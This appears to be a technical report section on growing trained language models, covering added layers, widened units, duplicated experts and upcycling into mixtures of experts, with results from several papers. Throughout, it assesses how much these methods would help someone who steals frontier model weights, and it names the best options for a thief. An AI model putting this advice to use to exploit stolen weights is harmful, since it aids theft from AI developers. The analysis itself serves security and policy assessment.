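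A developer can make an added layer function-preserving by starting its correction at zero. Suppose the layer computes W₂·f(W₁·h), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is a simple function with f(0) = 0. If both tables are zero, the layer can never learn, because each table's training signal is multiplied by a quantity that the other table makes zero. If W₁ is copied from the seed and only W₂ is zero, the correction is still zero, but W₂ receives a signal at the first step, so the layer begins to train. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, found that this variant converged as fast as plain copying and avoided the jump in loss that plain copying causes.

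According to Wang and colleagues, the better order depends on how long the seed has trained. They found that in well-trained models, including their own and open ones such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the average size of the weights rises fairly smoothly from the early layers to the late ones. Interposition preserves this rise but makes it more gradual. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer right after the last one, which in their 20-layer seed produced a drop in weight size about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Part of the later training then goes into repairing this drop.

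To find out when this starts to matter, they enlarged checkpoints from different points in training, using both orders. With a seed that had trained for 2,000 steps, neither order was consistently better. A difference appeared once the seed had trained on about 14 billion tokens, the compute-optimal budget for its 0.7 billion active weights. The gap was clear with a seed that had trained for 24,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens. After 16,000 further steps, the interposed model scored 45.7 and the stacked one 42.2. Interposition also did better when they quadrupled the depth, and in a short test on a model with 17 billion weights.

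Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, preferred stacking, but they trained their seeds on only 10 billion tokens. For their largest model, that is roughly 6 tokens per weight in the seed, well short of a compute-optimal budget, so the two results are compatible. Bu's results are harder to reconcile, because Bu found almost no difference between the two orders even though the seeds had apparently trained on nearly 200 tokens per weight. Those seeds were small dense models, trained with a different optimizer and judged by loss instead of benchmarks, and any of these differences could explain the result. A stolen frontier model will have trained far past one compute-optimal budget, so interposition is the safer choice for a thief.

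### Adding width

A small network with two inputs, two units and one output is enough to show how widening works. Let the inputs be 1 and 2:

- Unit A multiplies the inputs by 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 4.
- Unit B multiplies them by 1 and 1, which gives 3.
- The output is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 5.

To widen the network, a developer adds a copy of unit A with the same incoming weights and gives A and its copy each half of A's original outgoing weight, or 0.25. The output is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 3, which is still 5. The two units always have the same value, so the widened network matches the original on every input, which makes the widening function-preserving.

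The problem appears in training, because A and its copy receive identical updates. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and the optimizer moves the weight in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is too high and the error signal there is 1. The gradient of each outgoing weight is the error signal times the unit's value, which is 4 for both units. The gradient of each incoming weight is the error signal times the outgoing weight times the input, which is 0.25 for the first input and 0.5 for the second in both units. With a learning rate of 0.01, both outgoing weights become 0.21, and both sets of incoming weights become 1.9975 and 0.995. The copies remain identical after this step and every later one, so the network with three units can do no more than it could with two.

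Starting the two copies with slightly different weights prevents this. If the developer splits the outgoing weight into 0.3 and 0.2 instead of two equal parts, the output is still 5, but the incoming gradients are 0.3 and 0.6 for one unit and 0.2 and 0.4 for the other, so the copies begin to separate. Adding a little random noise to the copy's weights has a similar effect but slightly changes the output.

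According to Du and colleagues, Net2Net (2015) introduced function-preserving growth to modern networks by splitting units at random and inserting layers that at first pass their input through unchanged. bert2BERT later applied the splitting to BERT, an early language model. LiGO instead trains a mapping that computes the large model's weights from the small model's, and LEMON adds a parameter to the splitting so that the copies are not symmetrical. Most of this work used BERT-sized models. Du and colleagues write that the largest earlier language-model test with a proper baseline was LiGO's, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 15 billion tokens.

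### Duplicating experts

In a mixture of experts, a developer can add width by copying whole experts, without changing the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues double both the number of experts and the number the router selects for each token, and copy the router's weights along with the experts. The router then selects both copies of every expert it would have chosen before. If the weights it assigns to the selected experts add up to one, each copy gets half the original's share, as in the network with the duplicated unit, and the output is unchanged.

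Exact copies receive identical gradients here too, so Wang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation 1% that of the original weights. After 20,000 further steps, the enlarged model scored 45.5 with this noise, 44.9 with ten times as much and 44.5 with none. It did much worse when the new experts were random instead of copied.

Gaps of a point or less are not very reliable in these experiments. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test that makes up a twelfth of the average, fell from 62.5% to 48.4% between two neighbouring checkpoints of the seed, which alone lowers the average by 1.2 points. The advantage of interposition over stacking is more reliable, since it was three times as large and came mostly from MMLU, which makes up half of the average.

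Doubling the experts without selecting more of them per token gave poor results, so making use of the extra capacity takes more computation per token. In the 3-billion-weight model, duplicating the experts raised the active weights from 0.70 to 0.89 billion, and doubling the layers raised them to 1.0 billion. Adding layers generally gave the better score for the same number of training steps. Wang and colleagues think this is because new experts need longer to take on separate tasks. When they used both methods, the order made no difference to the final score.

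Widening a dense model has worked less well. Du and colleagues grew models from 400 million to 1.1 billion weights, filling in the new weights with copies, zeros, random numbers or the output of a learned mapping. None of these methods beat training from scratch with the same compute. A thief therefore has a better way to widen a stolen mixture of experts than a stolen dense model.

### Failures that don't show in the loss

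The network with a duplicated unit also shows why growth can fail without anyone noticing. If the copies never separate, the loss keeps falling, but only as far as it would have in the smaller model. Because that loss curve looks plausible, a developer has to compare each copy directly with its original to see whether they are drifting apart.

Such failures are a main subject of *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), a report on the LightningLM family of models. Shravan grew the family in four stages, from a dense model with 1.78 billion weights through mixtures of experts with 5 and 9 billion to one with about 119 billion. Shravan writes that several mistakes produced a plausible checkpoint or a plausible loss while breaking something the run depended on, and that these were the expensive ones. Shravan re-randomises part of each cloned expert to stop the clones from collapsing into one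 another.

A method that works at one size may also fail at the next. Shravan trained smaller models using compact add-on tables and periodically merged them into the main weights. This worked for models with fewer than a billion weights, but at the largest size training diverged and Shravan abandoned the merging.

The report shows that someone can grow a model this large on a single machine with eight processors, but it doesn't show that the result is good, because it gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained from scratch. According to Shravan, many laboratories grow models, but few publish which parts of a trained model tolerate the change. A thief who takes the weights without the laboratory's notes would have to find this out by experiment, and short pilot runs are likely to miss faults that appear late or only at full size.

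### What growth saves with a cheap seed

Du and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch on 300 billion tokens. They also trained a smaller model with a quarter as many layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it and trained the result. The stacked model reached the same loss after 194 billion tokens. They report this as a 54.6% speed-up because 300 is 54.6% more than 194, but it is a 35% saving in tokens.

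The benefit did not shrink with size. The speed-up was 49.1% at 1.1 billion weights and 54.5% at 3 billion, the latter measured at 240 billion tokens. Du and colleagues also trained a model with 410 million weights on 750 billion tokens, more than ninety times the compute-optimal amount, and the grown model was still ahead. They fitted a curve to the gap and expect it to remain substantial beyond 8 trillion tokens, though this is an extrapolation from one small model. Any crossover point in these experiments is therefore very distant.

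The seed takes little compute to train, so a thief saves little by stealing one. Training a quarter-depth model on 10 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training the full model on 2.5 billion, which is less than 1% of the run from scratch. Du and colleagues include it in their totals. Nearly all of the 35% saving therefore comes from the growth method, and hardly any from the compute already spent on the seed. A developer with no stolen weights can get the same saving by training its own seed for a few days.

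These results help a thief only by showing how to enlarge a model. They also reduce the advantage of stealing weights, because a developer without them can train a small model and enlarge it instead of training a large one from scratch.

### What a well-trained seed adds

Wang and colleagues come closer to the thief's situation because they enlarge models that have already been trained for a long time. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion weights for 96,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, nearly thirty times its compute-optimal budget. They saved checkpoints during this run, doubled the layers of each by interposition, and trained every enlarged model with the same extra compute, 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The baseline was a model of the enlarged size, about 6 billion weights, trained from scratch with the same compute.

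| Seed's training before enlargement | Tokens | Score after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | none | 38.8 |
| 8,000 steps | 34 billion | 42.1 |
| 24,000 steps | 101 billion | 46.0 |
| 48,000 steps | 201 billion | 47.2 |
| 72,000 steps, before the decay | 302 billion | 47.9 |
| 96,000 steps, after the decay | 403 billion | 48.5 |

Spending more compute on the seed model before enlarging it gave a better final model, with diminishing returns. The first quarter of the seed's training provided about three quarters of the gain over starting from scratch.

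In the published scores, the model grown from the 24,000-step seed reached 46.0 after 14,000 further steps. The model trained from scratch first scored that high after 42,000 steps of the same size, so the estimated saving in extra compute is about two thirds. The model grown from the finished seed reached 48.5, which the model trained from scratch had not matched when Wang and colleagues stopped training it at 46,000 steps. The crossover point for that seed is therefore later, and the estimated saving is at least about 70%.

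The advantage is much smaller when the compute used to train the seed is included. Wang and colleagues set a fixed total compute budget and trained each enlarged model with what remained after training its seed. Models grown from seeds trained for 8,000 to 32,000 steps averaged about 47 over their last few evaluations, compared with 45.8 for the model trained from scratch. Growing from a 64,000-step seed, which left little compute for the larger model, gave an average of 45.4. They call growth comparable or slightly superior by this measure. Most of the two-thirds saving therefore goes to whoever obtains a seed without having to train it, while the laboratory that trained the seed gains little.

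Like the developers who continue training at the same size, Wang and colleagues prefer a checkpoint saved before the final decay of the learning rate, because the gains from using later checkpoints levelled off once the decay had begun. They suspect that the constant learning rate they used after every enlargement was wrong for the decayed seeds. But the finished seed still gave a slightly better model than the last one before the decay, so a thief seems to lose little by lacking the earlier checkpoint. Starting with an empty optimizer also does little harm here, since Bu reached similar final losses whether keeping, copying or resetting the running averages.

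The enlarged model scored 48.5, only slightly above the finished seed's 48.1, after extra training that took about a fifth of the compute already spent on the seed. This comparison is unfair to the larger model, because the seed had been through its final decay, which raised its score by about 3 points, and the enlarged model had not. A thief would finish with a decay too and could expect a similar rise. But nobody has published results for that last stage, so it is unknown how far the finished large model would end up above the stolen one.

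### From 17 billion to 70 billion weights

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure at a larger scale in a single run on 1 trillion tokens. They trained a mixture of experts with 17 billion weights on about 600 billion tokens, then doubled its layers to get 35 billion weights. After 300 billion more tokens, they doubled its experts to get 70 billion weights and trained it on the last 100 billion tokens. The number of active weights rose from 2.2 billion to 3.5 billion and then to 5.6 billion. The final model scored 64.17.

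| The 70-billion model compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The 17-billion seed at the time of enlargement | +5.62 |
| The 35-billion model before its experts were doubled | +2.21 |
| The 17-billion model, trained further to equal total compute | +2.96 |
| Training from scratch with equal extra compute | +6.18 |

The last row gives the main result, a 10.6% improvement over training from scratch. How much this tells a thief depends on the size of the model trained from scratch, which appears to have been 17 billion weights. Wang and colleagues publish a full series of scores for a model of that size trained from scratch, but none for a 35- or 70-billion one.

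If so, the 6.18 points probably overstate the benefit. By the rule for estimating compute, the two enlarged stages took about 9.7 × 10²¹ operations, somewhat more than training the seed took. Using that much compute on the 17-billion model means training it on about 340 tokens per active weight, far past the compute-optimal amount. A developer with the same compute and no seed would train a larger model on fewer tokens and probably do better than the baseline. The comparison at the smaller scale doesn't have this problem, because the baseline there was the same size as the enlarged model.

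The 2.96 points are more reliable, and they are useful for deciding whether to enlarge stolen weights or just train them further. Enlarging the model was clearly better in the end, but the advantage was slow to appear. By the compute rule, the 35-billion stage took as much compute as 31,000 more steps of the 17-billion model. After those steps the 17-billion model scored about 61.1, compared with 62.0 for the 35-billion model. Doubling the experts then added 2.2 points in 5,000 steps, while the same compute raised the 17-billion model's score by less than half a point. A thief with limited compute might therefore see little benefit from enlarging the model, at least by adding layers.

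The run has other limits as evidence about stolen weights. It is a single run, and Wang and colleagues used their own data and recipe throughout. They also never lowered the learning rate, so neither the seed nor the final model was finished, as stolen weights would be. Most of the tests are multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of ability on long programming tasks or research.

Developers can also use a trained model as a temporary substitute for part of a larger one. In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) split a new 12-layer model with 1.3 billion weights into two halves. They trained each half separately inside a frozen 4-layer model that stood in for the other half, then joined the halves and trained them together for a while. Leaving out the operations needed to train the frozen model, which a thief would not have to perform, the joined model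 matched ordinary training with 255 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 268 × 10¹⁸, a saving of 5%. This is too little to justify a theft, and the method needed 40% more tokens. It could still appeal to someone whose processors are in two places, because the halves exchange no data until they are joined.

### Starting from almost nothing

Du and colleagues showed that a seed can take little compute to train. Bu goes further, using seeds with only one layer or none. A model with no layers has only a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and a table that turns those lists into predictions.

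In Bu's main experiment, the seed trains for the first 80% of the planned tokens. Bu then expands it to 60 layers and 7 billion weights in one step and trains the full model on the remaining 20%. The compute relative to a normal run is

0.8 × (weights of the seed / weights of the full model) + 0.2

The one-layer seed has 0.27 billion weights, so this comes to 0.8 × 0.27/7 + 0.2, or about 0.23. This saves 77%, which Bu rounds to 80%, or a fivefold speed-up. The final loss was within 0.2% of the loss of a 7-billion-weight model trained at full size from the start.

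A sixty-layer model can benefit from doing most of its training as a one-layer model, even though the loss jumps so high at the expansion that all earlier progress seems lost. Bu tested this by training a full-size model from scratch for only as long as the expanded model had trained at full size, with the same learning-rate schedule. The model trained from scratch had a clearly higher loss.

The expansion must come while the learning rate is still high and enough tokens remain for the large model to catch up. With a schedule that lowers the rate gradually from the beginning, language models expanded after about half the run no longer caught up. A small model with 12 layers took about 16 billion tokens to catch up, and Bu reports that this amount changed little with model size, up to 1 billion weights.

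The fivefold figure may not apply to a frontier model. Bu's stated settings imply that the 7-billion-weight run covered only about 39 billion tokens, fewer than 6 per weight. A model that size has used little of its capacity by then, so any damage the shortcut did to that capacity might not show in the loss. Bu's other runs used more realistic amounts of data, with 50 tokens per weight for dense models of up to 2 billion weights and 100 for small mixtures of experts, and the speed-up was still three- to fivefold. But Bu reports only the loss on one collection of web text, with no benchmark results. The results also conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who filled the added layers with random numbers, one of the two methods Bu recommends, and got worse models than by training from scratch. Du and colleagues suspect that their version did poorly because its designers had meant it for many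 small enlargements instead of one large one.

| Experiment | Seed | Compute counted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 7 billion weights | quarter of the layers, 10 billion tokens | total | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 to 6 billion | half of the layers, 101 billion tokens | total | about 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 to 6 billion | the same | extra | about 67% |
| Bu, 7 billion weights | one layer, 80% of the run | total | 77% |

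(The two figures for Wang and colleagues are estimates from their published scores.)

### How much the theft adds

If a seed model that takes very little compute to train can speed up a run fivefold, using a stolen model instead saves little more. Suppose a finished model is exactly as good a starting point as a one-layer model trained on the same tokens. Stealing the finished model then saves the thief only the compute needed to train the one-layer model. In Bu's 7-billion-parameter run, that is about 3% of the compute of a normal run, and the expansion and later training take another 20%. The theft would therefore reduce the thief's own compute by 13%, or by 8% if the alternative is a seed with no layers.

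Bu has some evidence for this assumption. Expanding from one layer worked about as well as expanding from six when both happened at the same point in training, although the six-layer seed had taken much more compute to train. Bu concludes that developers should always start from the seed that takes the least compute. But all the seeds were small and came from the same training set-up. None was a finished model from a much longer run, so the experiment doesn't test stolen weights directly.

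The scores of Wang and colleagues point the other way. Consider three developers who can each afford 14,000 steps of the 6-billion model:

- One trains it from scratch and reaches about 39.
- One trains its own half-depth seed for 8,000 steps, enlarges it and spends the rest on the larger model. It reaches about 41.
- One steals the finished seed, enlarges it and reaches 48.5.

The second developer would also have needed far more compute to reach the same result. In the experiments, the least compute needed to reach 48.5, including training the seed, was equivalent to about 47,000 steps. The theft saves about 70% of that, even though the honest developer also uses growth.

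The two estimates, 8 to 13% and about 70%, differ because the self-made seeds had trained on different amounts of data. In the second case, the self-made seed had trained on 34 billion tokens and the stolen one on 403 billion. Bu's one-layer seed trains on most of the tokens in the run, which takes little compute because the model is so small. No one has tried this with Wang and colleagues' models. If a one-layer model trained on 400 billion tokens proved as good a seed as the finished 3-billion-parameter model, stealing the weights would have almost no advantage.

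Even a small model that takes little compute to train needs text, which the formula leaves out. To replace a stolen model that had trained on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to collect a comparable amount of text and train the small model on it. A thief that already has good data loses little by doing this, but stolen weights give other thieves the effect of data they may not be able to buy.

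## Converting a dense model into a mixture of experts

Converting a dense model into a mixture of experts (MoE), known as upcycling, adds capacity with a smaller increase in compute per token than adding layers does. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022), a Google paper, proposed it as a way to reuse compute already spent on dense models. According to *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024), the developers of MiniCPM, Qwen2 and reportedly Mixtral have since used it, but they shared few details.

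### The steps

Each layer of a dense model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Upcycling changes only the feed-forward blocks:

1. Copy the trained feed-forward block once for each expert.
2. Add a new router, usually with random weights, to choose the experts for each token.
3. Copy the attention parts and all other weights unchanged.
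4. Rescale the experts' weights if necessary, so that the new model's output starts close to the old one's.
5. Train the whole model on more text, with a penalty if the router sends most tokens to a few experts.

The penalty matters because routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) reports that without it, some experts went unused and the loss stopped improving early.

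The feed-forward blocks hold about three quarters of a typical model's weights, so copying them makes the model much larger. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) converted a dense model with 1.1 billion weights into an MoE with 6.8 billion. The MoE used two of its eight experts for each token, which took about 1.75 times the dense model's compute. Using only one would have kept the compute per token almost the same.

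Processor time can rise more than compute, as Wei and colleagues also found. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and an MoE with the same number of active weights, and the MoE took about 1.6 times as long per token.

Whether the output needs rescaling depends on how the router calculates the experts' shares. Some routers pick the top experts first and then convert only their scores into shares, which add up to one. The experts start as identical copies, so with these routers their weighted average equals the dense block's output and the conversion is function-preserving.

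Other routers convert all the scores into probabilities before keeping the largest. With eight experts and an untrained router, a single selected expert's output is then multiplied by about one eighth, which makes it much too small. He et al. still got better results with this order, provided they enlarged the experts' weights to compensate. They suspect this order preserves useful information about how strongly the router prefers an expert. When they converted a 15-billion-weight model to eight experts with one active, the rescaling lowered the training loss by 1.5%.

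### Slicing the block into smaller experts

Many recent MoEs use dozens of small experts instead of a few large ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. To build such a model, a developer cuts the dense feed-forward block into slices, then copies the slices. Cutting the block doesn't change its output, which is the sum of the slices' outputs.

He and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four half-size experts, two of them active. The developer cuts the block into halves A and B and copies each half once:

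| Expert | Contents | Router's probability for one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | half A | 0.3 |
| 2 | half B | 0.3 |
| 3 | half A | 0.2 |
| 4 | half B | 0.2 |

To reproduce the dense block, the router has to select one A and one B. An untrained router could just as well select experts 1 and 3, which are both copies of half A. Two of the six possible pairs repeat one half and leave out the other. With 64 experts made from eight slices and eight experts active, only about 0.4% of the possible selections contain every slice. He et al. found that a model converted this way had a very high loss and never got back to the dense model's level.

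The solution, called virtual group initialization, gives experts 1 and 2 the same router weights and does the same for experts 3 and 4. At first, the two experts in each group always get equal probabilities, so the router selects both or neither, though training can later separate them.

The output is still too small. If half A contributes 6 to some value and half B contributes 4, the dense block outputs 10, but the MoE in the table's example outputs 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3. An untrained router gives each expert a probability of about 0.25 on average, so the MoE's output is typically a quarter of the dense block's.

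He and colleagues therefore enlarge the weights until the output is four times as large. The block in their 15-billion-weight model multiplies its input by one table of weights, squares the positive results and multiplies them by a second table. If both tables grow by a factor s, the output grows by s³: the first table contributes s² because of the squaring, and the second contributes s. The factor needed here is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. In general it is

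s = ∛(copies of each slice × slices² / active experts)

This factor is ∛(2 × 2² / 2) = ∛4 in the table's example and ∛(8 × 8² / 8) = 4 for the model with 64 experts. Of the three factors that He and colleagues tried, 4 was the best. The correction is approximate. It makes the example's output 12 instead of 10, but further training can remove an error of that size.

Slicing helped most in short runs. After 100 billion tokens of further training, the 15-billion-weight model did best with 64 small experts and slightly worse with 256. In runs of a trillion tokens or more, small and full-size experts ended at similar losses.

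### Why copied experts stay alike

An MoE benefits from its extra weights only if the experts learn different things. Upcycling makes the experts identical copies, and the untrained router sends tokens to them roughly at random. Each expert therefore trains on a random sample of the same text and receives nearly the same updates on average.

The router also has little to learn from at first. If it selects two experts with the same output and their shares add up to one, changing the shares doesn't change the result, so the training signal for those shares is zero. The signal appears only once the copies begin to differ, whereas the experts in a model trained from scratch differ from the first step.

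The copies separate because they see different tokens, but this can take a long time. Komatsuzaki and colleagues, and Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Marco-MoE*, cite this slow separation as one reason upcycled models lose ground to models trained from scratch. Liew and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the dense model is overtrained, because its weights are already close to the best values for a dense model, so further training changes the copies little.

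A higher learning rate helps the experts diverge. He et al. converted a dense model with 2 billion weights and continued training it either at the low rate where pretraining had ended or at a rate raised back to its original peak. The low rate gave a lower loss at first, but the loss then stopped improving and the higher rate overtook it. The cosine similarity between the experts and the original feed-forward block, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, stayed close to 1 at the low rate and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at the high one. Liew et al. also found that the low final rate worked worse than the rate they used for an MoE trained from scratch.

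**Drop-Upcycling** (Nakamura et al., 2025) makes the experts different before training starts. For each expert, the developer randomly chooses some of the units in the copied block and replaces their weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread. If the developer does this to half of each expert's units, two experts copied from the same block share on average only a quarter of its original units. But the new model no longer reproduces the dense model's output, so some of what the thief stole is lost at once and has to be relearned.

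Jiang and colleagues used this method at Alibaba to build two multilingual models from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a dense model with 0.6 billion weights:

| | Marco-Nano | Marco-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Slices per feed-forward block | 8 | 4 |
| Experts per layer | 232 | 256 |
| Copies of each slice | 29 | 64 |
| Active experts | 8 | 8 |
| Total weights | 8 billion | 17.3 billion |
| Active weights | 0.6 billion | 0.86 billion |

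With 64 copies of each slice, specialization depends heavily on how the copies are made different. But *Marco-MoE* doesn't isolate the effect of Drop-Upcycling. It compared upcycling with training from scratch over 100 billion tokens, and upcycling converged faster, as it usually does in short runs.

Others found no benefit from similar measures. In one test, He and colleagues randomized half of each expert's weights. Liew and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues each added random noise to the copies instead. A little noise does seem to have helped slightly when Wang and colleagues duplicated the experts of a model that was already an MoE. The negative results don't rule out a benefit from Drop-Upcycling, because noise leaves the copied weights mostly intact, and the test by He and colleagues ran for only about 110 billion tokens, while the advantage of more varied experts is supposed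 to show in long runs.

### When a run from scratch catches up

Published estimates of the crossover point, where an MoE trained from scratch catches up with an upcycled one, vary widely. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tested several sizes of T5, a family of Google language models. In the smallest, they replaced half of the feed-forward blocks with sets of 32 experts and found that the crossover came after about 120% of the compute spent on the dense model. They recommend upcycling for budgets below 100% of that compute.

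This result has been read in two ways. Komatsuzaki and colleagues plot both runs against *extra* training time, which suggests that the losses meet when each run has used 120% of the dense model's compute. Muennighoff and colleagues and Liew and colleagues instead take it to mean that for a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, an MoE trained from scratch needs 2.4 trillion tokens to match an upcycled one trained on a further 0.4 trillion. The plot supports the first reading, under which a thief would save nothing at the stated point. Under the second, the thief would save five sixths of the training tokens.

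Muennighoff and colleagues ran their own comparison at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory. They took OLMo-1B, a dense model with about 1 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, converted it into an MoE with eight experts, two of them active, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. They also trained an MoE of the same design from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up with the converted one after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead from about 600 billion.

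They report the crossover at 25% of the dense model's compute, but that figure is a ratio of tokens. If the second active expert raises the compute per token 1.75-fold, as in Liew and colleagues' models, the crossover came at about 44% of the dense model's compute. That is still far below both 120% and the 200% in Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb, which Liew and colleagues call only a rough recommendation.

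Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- **Training of the dense model.** OLMo-1B had seen about 2,000 tokens per weight, roughly a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this left its weights little room to change.
- **Routing.** In much of the T5 model, each expert chose its tokens, which guarantees every expert the same amount of work. In the OLMo model, each token chose its experts.
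- **Type of model.** T5 reads a text with one network and writes with another, unlike OLMo and most current language models.
- **Learning rate.** Komatsuzaki and colleagues partly attribute the faster progress of their run from scratch to its higher learning rate. Different rates for the upcycled model could therefore have moved the crossover.

OLMo-1B also lacked a normalization step that Muennighoff and colleagues later found to make training more stable, and its random initialization was less suitable. These faults don't explain the early crossover, because the MoE they trained from scratch had them too. But a developer training from scratch can correct both, including the initialization, which can't be changed in an existing model. The upcycled model would probably have fallen behind even sooner against a from-scratch run with both corrected.

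### A scaling law for upcycling

Liew and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by measuring how the loss depends on the amount of training before and after the conversion. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, converted them to eight experts with two active, and fitted a formula to the results. They fitted another to MoEs trained from scratch:

upcycled: loss = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 × ln D₁) + 8.53 × N^(−0.112) + 0.165

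from scratch: loss = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 7.05 × N^(−0.080) + 0.165

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after the conversion, and D is the number used to train from scratch. N is the number of weights in the dense model, excluding the tables that translate between tokens and internal representations.

Training the dense model for longer has two effects on the upcycled model. The factor D₁^(−0.043) lowers the starting loss, but D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, where a larger value makes each further token less useful. For a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the exponent of D₂ is −0.062. A run from scratch starts with a much higher loss but improves faster, with a corresponding exponent of −0.161.

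Liew and colleagues define a threshold D\*. If the dense model trained on D\* tokens and the upcycled model on another D\*, then an MoE trained from scratch on D\* tokens has the same loss. They estimate the threshold as

D\* ≈ 4 × n^(−0.7 + 0.04 × ln n) billion tokens

where n is the dense model's size in billions of weights. This gives 4 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights. For 7 and 70 billion weights it gives 1.2 and 0.4 billion, though those sizes are well beyond the range of the experiments.

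The two formulas also show how many tokens a run from scratch needs to match a particular upcycled model. For a dense model with 1 billion weights, they give:

| Dense training | Training after conversion | From scratch, for the same loss | Thief's saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.15 billion | 13% |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | 25 billion | none |
| 30 billion | 3 billion | 5.3 billion | 43% |
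| 2 trillion | 500 billion | 750 billion | 33% (extrapolated) |

The top two rows lie on either side of the threshold. With 1 billion tokens in each phase, upcycling is better than training from scratch. With 30 billion in each phase, training from scratch reaches the same loss with fewer tokens than the upcycled model needs after conversion, so it is the better choice even for a thief who got the dense weights for free.

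The third row is a case where the threshold can mislead someone assessing a theft. Liew and colleagues call upcycling efficient only if a run from scratch would need more tokens than the *dense* model used. Here a run from scratch needs 5.3 billion tokens and the dense model used 30 billion, so upcycling fails their test. But the thief did not have to train the dense model. Upcycling takes the thief 3 billion tokens instead of 5.3 billion, a saving of 43%. The conversion can therefore be worthwhile far above D\* for someone who holds a heavily trained model and plans a short continuation.

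The bottom row corresponds to the comparison with OLMo-1B. The formulas predict that a run from scratch needs 37% as many tokens as the dense model was trained on to match 500 billion tokens of upcycled training. This is much closer to the 25% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured than to 120%, so long dense training can explain much of the disagreement.

The law is less useful for locating the crossover itself. It predicts that the upcycled model will have about 0.03 lower loss after 500 billion tokens each, with no crossover later. In the actual experiment, the model trained from scratch had already caught up by then. An error of this size isn't surprising, since the fitted formula was off by 0.015 on validation data and the dense models were trained on at most about 74 billion tokens, under a twentieth of what OLMo-1B had. It would be unwise to use the law to calculate a crossover point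 for a stolen frontier model.

Another result from Komatsuzaki and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation well. When they upcycled an image-recognition model from checkpoints at different stages of its training, the advantage over continuing to train the dense model was about the same each time. But an image model may behave differently, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with training from scratch.

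Liew and colleagues' law gives a clearer result for total compute. If no dense model exists yet, they find that training either a dense model or an MoE directly gives a lower loss than training a dense model in order to convert it. Upcycling therefore only makes sense for someone who already has the dense weights, such as a thief. The thief doesn't need the original training text, at least if similar text is available. In a small test, upcycling worked about equally well whether the converted model reused the dense model's data or trained on a separate part of the same collection.

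### Upcycling a 15-billion-weight model

The largest of these experiments is by He and colleagues at NVIDIA. They upcycled Nemotron-4 15B, the dense model that Parmar and colleagues had continued training, and trained the result on 1 trillion tokens. They compared it with Parmar and colleagues' longest run, which used the same trillion tokens.

| Model | Loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, before further training | 1.623 | 59.3% |
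| Dense, after 1 trillion more tokens | 1.377 | 65.3% |
| Upcycled, 64 small experts, 8 active | 1.320 | 66.2% |
| Upcycled, 8 full-size experts, 2 active | 1.306 | 67.6% |

He and colleagues highlight a gain from 65.3% to 67.6% for upcycling over further dense training. They didn't train an MoE from scratch at this size, so the result doesn't show that upcycling is better than doing that. They made that comparison only with their 2-billion-weight model, where upcycling gave a lower loss when the budget was much smaller than the original one. They left open what happens with larger budgets.

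Part of the 2.3-point gain also comes from extra compute, since the better model uses two full-size experts for every token. The version with 64 small experts needs about as much compute per token as the dense model, and its advantage is only 0.9 points. Further training accounts for 6 points, which the thief could get without converting the model. The benefit of conversion looks larger when measured by loss, which is 4.1% lower for the 64-expert version. He and colleagues also observed that the difference in MMLU scores grew during training.

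A thief could also enlarge a dense model by adding layers. Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared this with conversion to an MoE on a small T5 model, adding enough layers to match the MoE's running time. The deeper model soon improved on the original but did worse than the MoE. This limited evidence suggests that converting a stolen dense model is a better first choice than deepening it.

### Opposite decisions at Ai2 and Alibaba

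Ai2 still trains its MoEs from scratch. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report dated October 2026, give several reasons:

- Ai2 plans training runs far longer than the 500 billion tokens over which the upcycled OLMo model stayed ahead.
- If the dense model and the MoE share one compute budget, the dense phase uses up tokens that could have trained the MoE.
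- The dense model determines much of the new model's architecture and its starting weights, including any faults.
- Copied experts start out the same and have to learn to specialize, whereas experts with separate random weights can develop together with the router from the beginning.

They write that upcycling may still be attractive when a compatible dense model already exists and the further training is short, and they mention Drop-Upcycling as a possible improvement. They ran no new comparison, so their decision rests mainly on the published experiment with OLMo-1B.

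The point about a shared budget doesn't apply to a thief, who spends no compute on training the dense model. The other three points do apply, and the length of the planned run probably matters most.

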